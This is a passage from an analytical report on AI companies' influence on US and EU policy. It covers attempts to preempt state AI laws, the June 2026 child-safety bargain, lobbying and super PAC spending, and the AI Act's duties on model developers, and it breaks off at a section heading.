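The ten-year ban had the strongest backing of any of these. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick campaigned for it online, and House Republicans put it in President Trump's main tax bill. Companies mostly left the public lobbying to groups such as the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS. But every Democrat opposed the tax bill, so Republicans could lose only three of their own senators, and at least four had doubts about the ban.

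Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter and narrower version of the ban with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, then withdrew her support a day later. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that critics thought even this version would harm consumers. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the companies had persuaded the administration and the Republican leadership but could not keep the support of a handful of Republican senators.

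David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, led the next attempt, a late push to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Insurance Journal lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz among the large firms that had argued for preemption. Members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted the addition, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it.

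Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose part of their federal broadband money. An executive order cannot void a state law, so both measures relied on making legislators nervous. MultiState credits the funding threat, but not the task force, with persuading Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation that session. Commerce missed its 90-day deadline for the list, and the number of state bills kept rising.

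The administration had more success pressuring its own party directly. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that Republican legislators were hesitating over AI safety bills for fear of angering the White House, which also sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill on AI transparency and child safety. Some legislators resented the White House's calls. One complained of "unelected bureaucrats" interfering in state business, according to Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). This pressure came from the president's power over Republican politicians, and AI companies' cloud and advertising businesses had no obvious part in it.

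In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to override state laws on developer liability, avoid creating a new regulator and not require licenses for training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The industry praised it. Blackburn's own draft was similar but differed on copyright. According to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, the draft would have declared that unauthorized copying for AI training is not fair use. That would have exposed every developer that trains on copyrighted work, regardless of what else it owned. The White House framework only made recommendations, and it did not win the Democratic votes that a bill would need in the Senate.

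### The June bargain

In June 2026 the White House tried to buy those votes with child safety law. Blackburn led the negotiations, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. In return for preemption of some state AI laws, the White House would support three measures:

- The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give platforms a duty of care, meaning that they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors from features such as endless scrolling, notifications and appearance-altering filters. It had passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 and died in the House.
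- The NO FAKES Act would let people sue over unauthorized AI replicas of their voice or likeness.
- Age verification rules, most likely from the App Store Accountability Act, would make app stores and developers check users' ages.

The proposed preemption was narrower than the ten-year ban. Blackburn's office said states would lose only the power to legislate on subjects the package covered. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* contrasts this "subject-matter" approach with proposals to stop states from regulating whole categories of AI activity. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative group that met White House officials on June 8, explained the reasoning to Politico: "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption".

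Officials met with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI the same day, according to *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026), the Politico article that quotes Schweppe. All four wanted preemption, but the rest of the package would have affected them very differently. The table lists the likely effects on each company and its known position.

| Company | Kids Online Safety Act | Age checks by app stores |
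|---|---|---|
| Meta | Large cost to Instagram and Facebook; dropped its opposition in June | Shifts work to Apple and Google; in favor |
| Google | Large cost to YouTube; not among the known supporters | Cost to its Play store; opposed |
| Apple | Smaller cost; already in favor | Cost to its App Store; opposed |
| Microsoft | Some cost to Xbox; already in favor | Small cost |
| Amazon | Some cost to Twitch; position unclear | Cost to its own app store; position unclear |
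| SpaceX (with X and xAI) | Cost to X; X already in favor | Some cost as an app developer |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Little cost without added chatbot rules | Some cost as app developers |

The government offered companies a gain on AI in return for concessions from their consumer businesses. This reversed the usual pattern, in which a government threatens a consumer business to win a concession on AI. A stand-alone lab could have received the same gain while giving up almost nothing. The exception was the GUARD Act, a chatbot bill that some child safety groups wanted in the package and that would have burdened ChatGPT as well.

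Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest had backed KOSA before Meta did, according to Fight for the Future's *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA* (2026), so their support was not a new concession. Google faced the worst terms because it would have had to make concessions on both YouTube and its app store. Meta had the most to trade because it had helped stop KOSA in 2024, and Blackburn stood to gain if it dropped its opposition. OpenAI had nothing comparable to offer because it had never obstructed the bill. Meta's breadth therefore meant that it had to concede more to get preemption, but also that it had something to offer in return.

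### What Meta asked for

Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA on June 16. Three days later, Reuters reported that Meta had sought more than AI preemption in return. According to the story, which Insurance Journal republished as *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), Meta proposed language making online companies immune under state law from claims over the safety or privacy of minors. Meta was facing thousands of such lawsuits. In the first to reach trial, a jury had already found against Meta and YouTube, with combined damages of $6 million.

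Meta said the provision would not end existing lawsuits or give it blanket immunity, and that it would set uniform national standards. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought it would end every pending case. Her members earn their living from such cases, but the wording Reuters reviewed covers "all claims", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's description. Blackburn's spokesperson said the office had not seen the language and "would never consider it".

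Meta may have wanted protection from the lawsuits, and age checks that other companies would have to carry out, more than it wanted freedom from state AI laws. The request therefore makes it less clear that Meta was making concessions on social media to gain an AI benefit. Josh Golin of the child safety group Fairplay thought Meta would accept a duty of care as long as it got its "pound of flesh", according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). Preemption was part of what Meta wanted in return, but nobody outside the company can say how large a part.

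### How the bargain came apart

Some companies disliked the deal, but they did not cause it to fail. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) lists other obstacles: a wide gap between the House and Senate, unease among child safety groups about giving up state laws, and disagreement among White House factions over how much to preempt. Supporters of preemption also had doubts. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted Congress to handle each issue separately, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, told the administration to abandon the deal because it conceded too much for such narrow preemption.

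The House then acted without the White House's package, voting 267 to 117 on June 29 for the KIDS Act, a collection of child safety bills that omitted both the duty of care and AI preemption. The act set national minimums and let states go further, according to Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026). CCIA welcomed the absence of a duty of care but regretted the weak preemption. For platform companies, this was arguably a better result than the bargain, because the House spared them the duty of care, the bargain's most expensive provision, without requiring anything in return.

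Blackburn and Cruz took the larger package to Trump on July 20, but he did not endorse it, according to Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. Cruz said the next day that he expected to support it if Blackburn introduced it, as the insurers' association NAMIC (2026) noted. But on August 5 his committee advanced KOSA by voice vote with no AI preemption attached. Its leaders wanted a clean bill, so one senator withdrew an amendment, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* does not list app store age checks among the measures.

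Meta gave up its opposition to KOSA and got none of the three things it wanted from Congress. The concession did it little harm, because KOSA had not become law either. The states' lawsuits over harm to children hurt it far more, and on August 26 Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars and change its products to settle them. "We didn't get there this Congress," a Meta official said of KOSA, adding that the settlement would lead "to basically the same place". Axios reported that the official would have preferred a law, since it would also bind competitors. Meta had hoped Congress would limit the powers of state attorneys general, but they obtained much of what KOSA would have required by suing.

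As Culpepper and Thelen would expect, the platforms could not count on their users here. Parents who blamed social media or a chatbot for a child's death sat in the committee room holding photographs. Meta and Google did get a smaller favor from the White House, but it did not change the legislation. According to a Politico report quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's activist blog post *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, Senator Chuck Grassley agreed to hear lower-ranking executives in place of Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai at a July hearing on child safety, and in exchange the White House backed one of his bills.

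### Whether "Big Tech" acted as one

The large companies came close to a common position only on preemption. Google, Meta and Microsoft argued for a national standard. Amazon was less visible, but it belongs, along with Google and Apple, to the Chamber of Progress, which campaigned against state AI bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). OpenAI took the same position throughout, and at the White House in August 2026 it again called for a single standard from Congress.

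Anthropic was the exception. Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban in June 2025, arguing that it would leave the country with neither state nor federal rules, and in August 2026 the company asked for mandatory federal testing. It does not object to a national standard, but it wants a demanding one in place before states lose their powers. The two stand-alone labs thus took opposite sides on preemption, and the integrated companies' cloud and chip businesses don't explain that split.

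The companies disagreed about everything attached to preemption in June because their consumer products differ. Meta pressed Congress and the states to require app stores, which Google and Apple run, to check users' ages. Apple accepted the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) but not the app store bill.

Trade groups hid some of these differences. CCIA, whose members have included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, was still asking senators in August to replace KOSA's duty of care with defined obligations, weeks after Meta had joined Apple in dropping any objection to the bill. NetChoice, which also has Google and Meta as members, opposed both KOSA and the app store bill that Meta had championed. A trade group's letter is therefore poor evidence of what any one member wants, and no one could make a deal with a senator on behalf of the whole industry.

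CCIA's letter also contains an unusually clear example of integrated companies seeking an advantage over labs. One of the chatbot bills originally covered only services whose "primary function" was a chatbot, which would have included ChatGPT but probably not an assistant inside WhatsApp or Google Search. Senators removed that limit, so companies that owned a large platform around their AI model lost the prospect of lighter treatment under the bill. CCIA asked the senators to focus the law instead on products designed for emotional relationships with users. The committee advanced the bills two days later.

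### What companies won inside state laws

The industry did better in the states than in Congress, though it clearly lost in Connecticut. CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026, and on May 7 it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment". CCIA had reason to hope for a veto, because Lamont's threat of one had stopped an earlier AI bill in 2024, but he signed SB 5.

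California shows that companies can win major concessions even when a law passes. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down and undergo yearly outside audits, and would have let the attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Legislators dropped an audit requirement before passing it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by signing Europe's code of practice or a federal testing agreement.

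New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained a new oversight office.

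Both governors had reasons to listen. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, and New York wants more of their offices. This structural power seems to belong to the industry as a whole, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California just as Google is, and the softer terms apply to every large developer whether or not it has other businesses. The compromise also shaped the federal bills. The House draft of June 2026 applied its main safety duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold California had used. By the time Congress considered replacing these laws, the companies had already removed the parts they most disliked.

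### The bills written for frontier models

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published that House draft on June 4 as the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden California's law requiring summaries of training data and turned the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal requirements that state attorneys general could still enforce.

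Unlike the ten-year ban, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Large developers would have had to explain publicly how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, objected that the draft turned a minimum for state protections into a maximum. His group had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

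On July 23 the same six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The original version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also describes a single legal process for restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the government would have to justify its order, and no federal official could use another power for the same purpose. The labs had reason to want this process after Anthropic's shutdown in June, because Anthropic had no such hearing when it received Lutnick's letter.

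In September John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, worked with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a stricter bill. It would override state AI laws and, in exchange, give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design against catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in court (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In this version, the duty attached to preemption applied to the AI business itself. Google would have had the same duty as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two other companies Reuters named as having such models.

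Semafor's sources considered this the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. But the negotiators still disagreed over who should run the tests, and no text is known to have come out since. The Republicans who had tried to save the June bargain also remained at odds. On September 30, Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

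### After the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and take over in January 2027. On November 19 Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced its override with floor preemption, a federal minimum under which stricter state laws survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The House's KIDS Act and the Senate committee's child safety bills had already taken the same approach, so the companies were losing the argument for a federal maximum in both AI and child safety legislation.

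The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, and the two chambers had not reconciled their versions of KOSA. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but think a federal standard is possible.

A federal floor could leave the companies worse off than no federal law, because it would add national duties without removing stricter state ones. It might help them if it satisfied legislatures that would otherwise write their own rules. Trump can veto a bill that leaves the states more freedom than he wants, and Democrats can refuse to pass one that restricts the states. California, New York and Connecticut keep their laws until one side gives way.

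## Lobbying and election spending

AI companies and their investors spent record sums on lobbying and elections while Congress repeatedly rejected preemption proposals. The integrated companies spend several times as much on federal lobbying as the labs do. But most of the known AI money in the 2026 congressional elections came from investors, OpenAI's president and Anthropic.

### Federal lobbying

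American companies must report each quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table gives each company's total for 2025 and for one recent quarter.

| Company | Type | 2025 | A recent quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Integrated | $26.3 million | $5.9 million (July–September) |
| Amazon | Integrated | $17.9 million | $4.4 million (January–March) |
| Alphabet | Integrated | $16.6 million | $5.3 million (April–June) |
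| Microsoft | Integrated | $10.1 million | about $3 million (April–June) |
| Nvidia | Chipmaker | $5.0 million | $1.3 million (April–June) |
| Anthropic | Lab | about $3 million | $2.0 million (April–June) |
| OpenAI | Lab | $3.0 million | $1.2 million (April–June) |

Most of the annual figures are from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and most of the quarterly figures are from its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Meta's latest quarterly figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Amazon's is from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Amazon's annual total is from Bloomberg, as reproduced in the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Bloomberg's total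 for Alphabet, $13.1 million, is lower than the one given here, probably because the two counts include different subsidiaries.

The labs are catching up in lobbying spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites Financial Times figures showing that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.2 million. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Growth continued in the third quarter, for which POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports a combined $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, up 61 percent from a year earlier. POGO, a watchdog group, seems to use a broader count than Issue One, so its total is not comparable with the figures in the table.

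None of these companies spends much on lobbying relative to its size. Alphabet's $16.6 million was about 0.004 percent of its 2025 revenue of about $403 billion. OpenAI's $3 million was about 0.02 percent of its revenue of roughly $13 billion, more than five times Alphabet's share. OpenAI could have matched Alphabet's entire lobbying budget with 0.13 percent of its revenue. The integrated companies' greater wealth is therefore a poor explanation for their higher spending. It seems more likely that they lobby more because more policy issues affect their businesses.

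### What the totals cover

A lobbying report lists the subjects and bills a company worked on but gives a single sum for all of them. According to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), the five biggest technology companies lobby on digital taxes, trade, privacy, copyright and content moderation as well as AI. Meta's filings for late 2025 covered children's online safety, AI regulation and exports of AI chips, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), so nobody outside Meta can say how much of its $26.3 million went on AI. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts AI lobbying by all organizations at a record $130 million in 2025, but any such figure depends on a judgment about which filings to count.

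A large lobbying total can be a sign of a company's legal and regulatory exposure as much as of its power. Meta was fighting the Kids Online Safety Act and thousands of lawsuits over harm to children, and a lab with no social network doesn't need lobbyists for either. Lobbying on many issues might still help a company influence AI policy, because a lobbyist who already meets a senator about privacy can bring up AI at the same meeting at almost no extra cost. Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta for 86, but the filings don't record what anyone said at a meeting, so they can't confirm that lobbyists do this.

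The totals also leave out a good deal. Trade groups report separately, and companies' own reports cover at most the part of their dues that pays for federal lobbying. NetChoice reported only $60,000 for the second quarter of 2026, although it fights technology laws in Congress, the states and the courts. The federal figures exclude spending on state lobbying, even though most American AI laws come from the states. They also exclude access that costs nothing. In the spring of 2026, for example, the White House appointed Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen to its council on AI.

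The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws gave the companies something they wanted, and Issue One presents it as a result of their lobbying. But Trump's own advisers wanted the order too, and the companies failed to get a law from Congress that year with the same lobbyists.

In the European Union, companies declare their yearly lobbying costs in a public transparency register, usually as a range. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, calculated from the register in October 2025 that the technology industry was spending about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared the most, about €10 million. Amazon and Microsoft declared about €7 million each, and Google about €4.5 million. These sums cover lobbying for each company's whole business, not only AI, and include only what the companies choose to declare.

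### Who paid for the election funds

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to tracker data in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

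| Fund | Known donors | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), their firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, other investors, the AI search company Perplexity | Light regulation and one national rule |
| Public First | Anthropic ($20 million to a linked nonprofit) | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's own committees | Meta | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
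| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | Mainly AI regulation |

The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025. NOTUS reported that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of that year. The filings behind Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) show less than half as much. Most of the difference is probably pledges and nonprofit money. In the first quarter of 2026, the super PAC raised another $25 million, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

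No integrated company appears among its main known donors. The Brockmans gave in their own names, so the money linked to OpenAI is not company money. Anthropic gave as a company to a nonprofit that, it said in February 2026, opposes federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI without adequate federal safeguards (WYSU, 2026).

Meta and Google put their money into state politics. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections that year through its own committees. Meta was slow to spend the money. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), had recorded $47.1 million in election spending by June 22 and attributes only $1.9 million of it, or 4 percent, to Meta. CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least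 a fifth of all contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races.

The choice makes sense for both companies because California's legislature was actually passing AI laws and also decides on social media and data centers. But it makes the federal funds a poor measure of integrated companies' power. Counts of AI super PACs also exclude executives' donations to ordinary party funds, including those by SpaceX's Elon Musk.

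### The primaries

Leading the Future seemed to do well at first. In March it spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann and $750,000 on Chris Gober, who both won Republican primaries in Texas, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 candidates the group had backed had won their primaries and one had lost.

A fund's win rate can overstate its influence on elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main election fund, which Andreessen Horowitz also financed. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A fund can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who don't need them, though those candidates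 may still be grateful.

The better test was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. According to Fortune (2026), it was the first primary in which the two sides had opposed each other.

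Bores came second, although his side spent almost twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier representative for its money. It may instead have wanted to show other legislators what could happen to them if they wrote a law like the RAISE Act. Election results would not show whether any of them dropped a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign.

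### The November results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Its largest bet on a competitive race was Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the other close races with significant AI money. These are the main ones:

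| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million to $4.8 million depending on the count, for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
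| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

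These results are weak evidence that AI money backfired. Democrats won both chambers, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, as did many other Republicans. Public First's one clear success in the table came in a race where it opposed a Republican. White's often-repeated total of $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races is also mostly cryptocurrency spending, since $64 million of it went to one Ohio Senate race.

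The results show that the money could not overcome a national swing. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left and had not secured a law overriding the states. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why large budgets failed

Voters had begun to care about AI, mainly because of data centers. On midterm election day, they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Graham's opponent in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. A legislator who might do a company a favor on an obscure bill has to be more careful when the bill's subject is an election issue.

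The AI industry made AI a more visible issue by raising hundreds of millions of dollars for the campaign, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Opponents can also use a donation from an unpopular industry against the candidate who benefits from it. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October AI super PACs were changing their tactics in response to a backlash in both parties.

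By late June, groups that favored AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and those that favored light regulation about $22 million, according to a count by Transformer that Fortune cites. Anthropic had helped pay for a campaign that offset much of the spending by its competitors' allies. The industry was divided, so its spending could not have supported a single position even if voters had been indifferent.

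Data centers are a particular political problem for integrated companies. What Culpepper and Thelen call platform power depends on users who like a service and would resent losing it. But someone who uses Google Search every day can still object to a nearby Google data center, or to its effect on electricity bills, and vote on that basis. A lab that rents its computing power can leave most of the dispute over data centers to its suppliers.

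### Research on lobbying and capture

Corporate influence is hard to measure from election results because many other factors affect them. Researchers have tried other methods, and each shows something different.

*Political Power and Market Power*, a working paper by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti first issued in 2021, comes closest to addressing the question of breadth. It combином records of American mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017, and compares two companies' combined lobbying spending before a merger with the merged company's spending afterwards. Lobbying rose after mergers and stayed higher, even though a merged company can get rid of duplicate lobbyists. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

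The before-and-after comparison makes it harder to attribute the rise simply to large companies lobbying more, but it doesn't fully settle the cause. Companies that expect to grow, or expect trouble from regulators, may be more likely both to merge and to hire lobbyists. The paper also measures how much companies spend on influence, not how much they get. A company that grows by merging might lobby more because it has become more powerful, or because it has acquired more that a government could attack, so the result is consistent with both predictions about breadth.

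Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) asked how influence happens. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* they interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts most often named these channels:

| Channel | Experts who named it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
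| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The ranking suggests that lobbying totals leave out much of companies' influence. Hassabis's months of briefings on a standards body, for instance, were agenda-setting. But interviews with 17 experts cannot show how often a channel works or whether it changed any particular rule. The experts may also have named agenda-setting often because it is easy to see. The interviews took place before the large election funds existed, and they do not separate integrated companies from labs.

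When a federal agency plans a rule or policy, it usually invites written comments from the public. In the newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On comments they had labeled by hand, the model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on the form of the citation. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

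A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Universities and civil society groups cited well over twice as many sources, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses. These numbers don't fit the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical material. When businesses cited their own work, nearly two-thirds of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with about two-fifths for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

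Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supply but not whether agencies use it, so the study cannot show who influenced a rule. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, because a company can describe how its own model works, which officials may badly need to know, without citing anything. The study's business category puts Google together with every other firm that commented, so the results cannot show whether a company's breadth matters.

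### Rules that few people watch

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies make the general case while their associations argue about the text of the law. A comment that disputes a definition rarely makes the news, but it can determine which products a rule covers.

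Older research gives reason to expect money to work better on AI regulation than in an election. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He argued that business usually gets its way when voters pay little attention, because officials then rely on its expertise and nobody punishes them for it, and that this advantage shrinks once an issue becomes prominent. Few voters could name any of the AI bills in the current Congress, of which POGO cites a count of at least 99.

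Research on how agencies respond to comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues summarize work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that businesses and other well-funded commenters have a disproportionate effect on final rules. In a later study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, agencies that cited a comment left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cite well-funded commenters to reject their arguments, partly to help the rule survive a lawsuit, so a company cited throughout a rule may have failed to change it.

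Formal comments are public, but Dickinson argues that agencies increasingly avoid formal rulemaking, because it has become slow and legally risky, and turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement. Outsiders find these harder to follow. The unpublished August 2026 framework for testing AI models is an extreme case. Integrated companies have the staff to work on many such texts at once, which is probably the most plausible way their larger lobbying operations help them. But OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft of the August framework, as Google did.

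## European AI rules and American trade threats

AI companies have to win over their own government in Washington and the state capitals, but in Europe that government bargains on their behalf. The Trump administration treats the big American technology companies as national champions, meaning firms whose success a government considers a national interest and defends at home or abroad. It has threatened the EU with tariffs over its digital rules and barred a former European commissioner from entering the United States. The EU meanwhile delayed part of its AI Act. The timing suggests a connection, but the delayed part mostly covers how organizations use AI, and the rules for developers of the most powerful models took effect on schedule.

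### The duties on model developers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It places the most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess loans. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like Gemini and GPT, and have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers must document how these models work, provide information to the companies that build products on them, adopt a policy for respecting European copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

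The law places further duties on developers of the most capable models because it treats these models as a systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, but for the first year it could not punish anyone for breaking them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage applies to the whole company's turnover, including Alphabet's search advertising, so a breach involving one Gemini model could bring a fine of up to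 about $12 billion, based on Alphabet's 2025 revenue. OpenAI's maximum for the same breach would be about $390 million, roughly one-thirtieth as much.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk.

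### Who signed and why Meta refused

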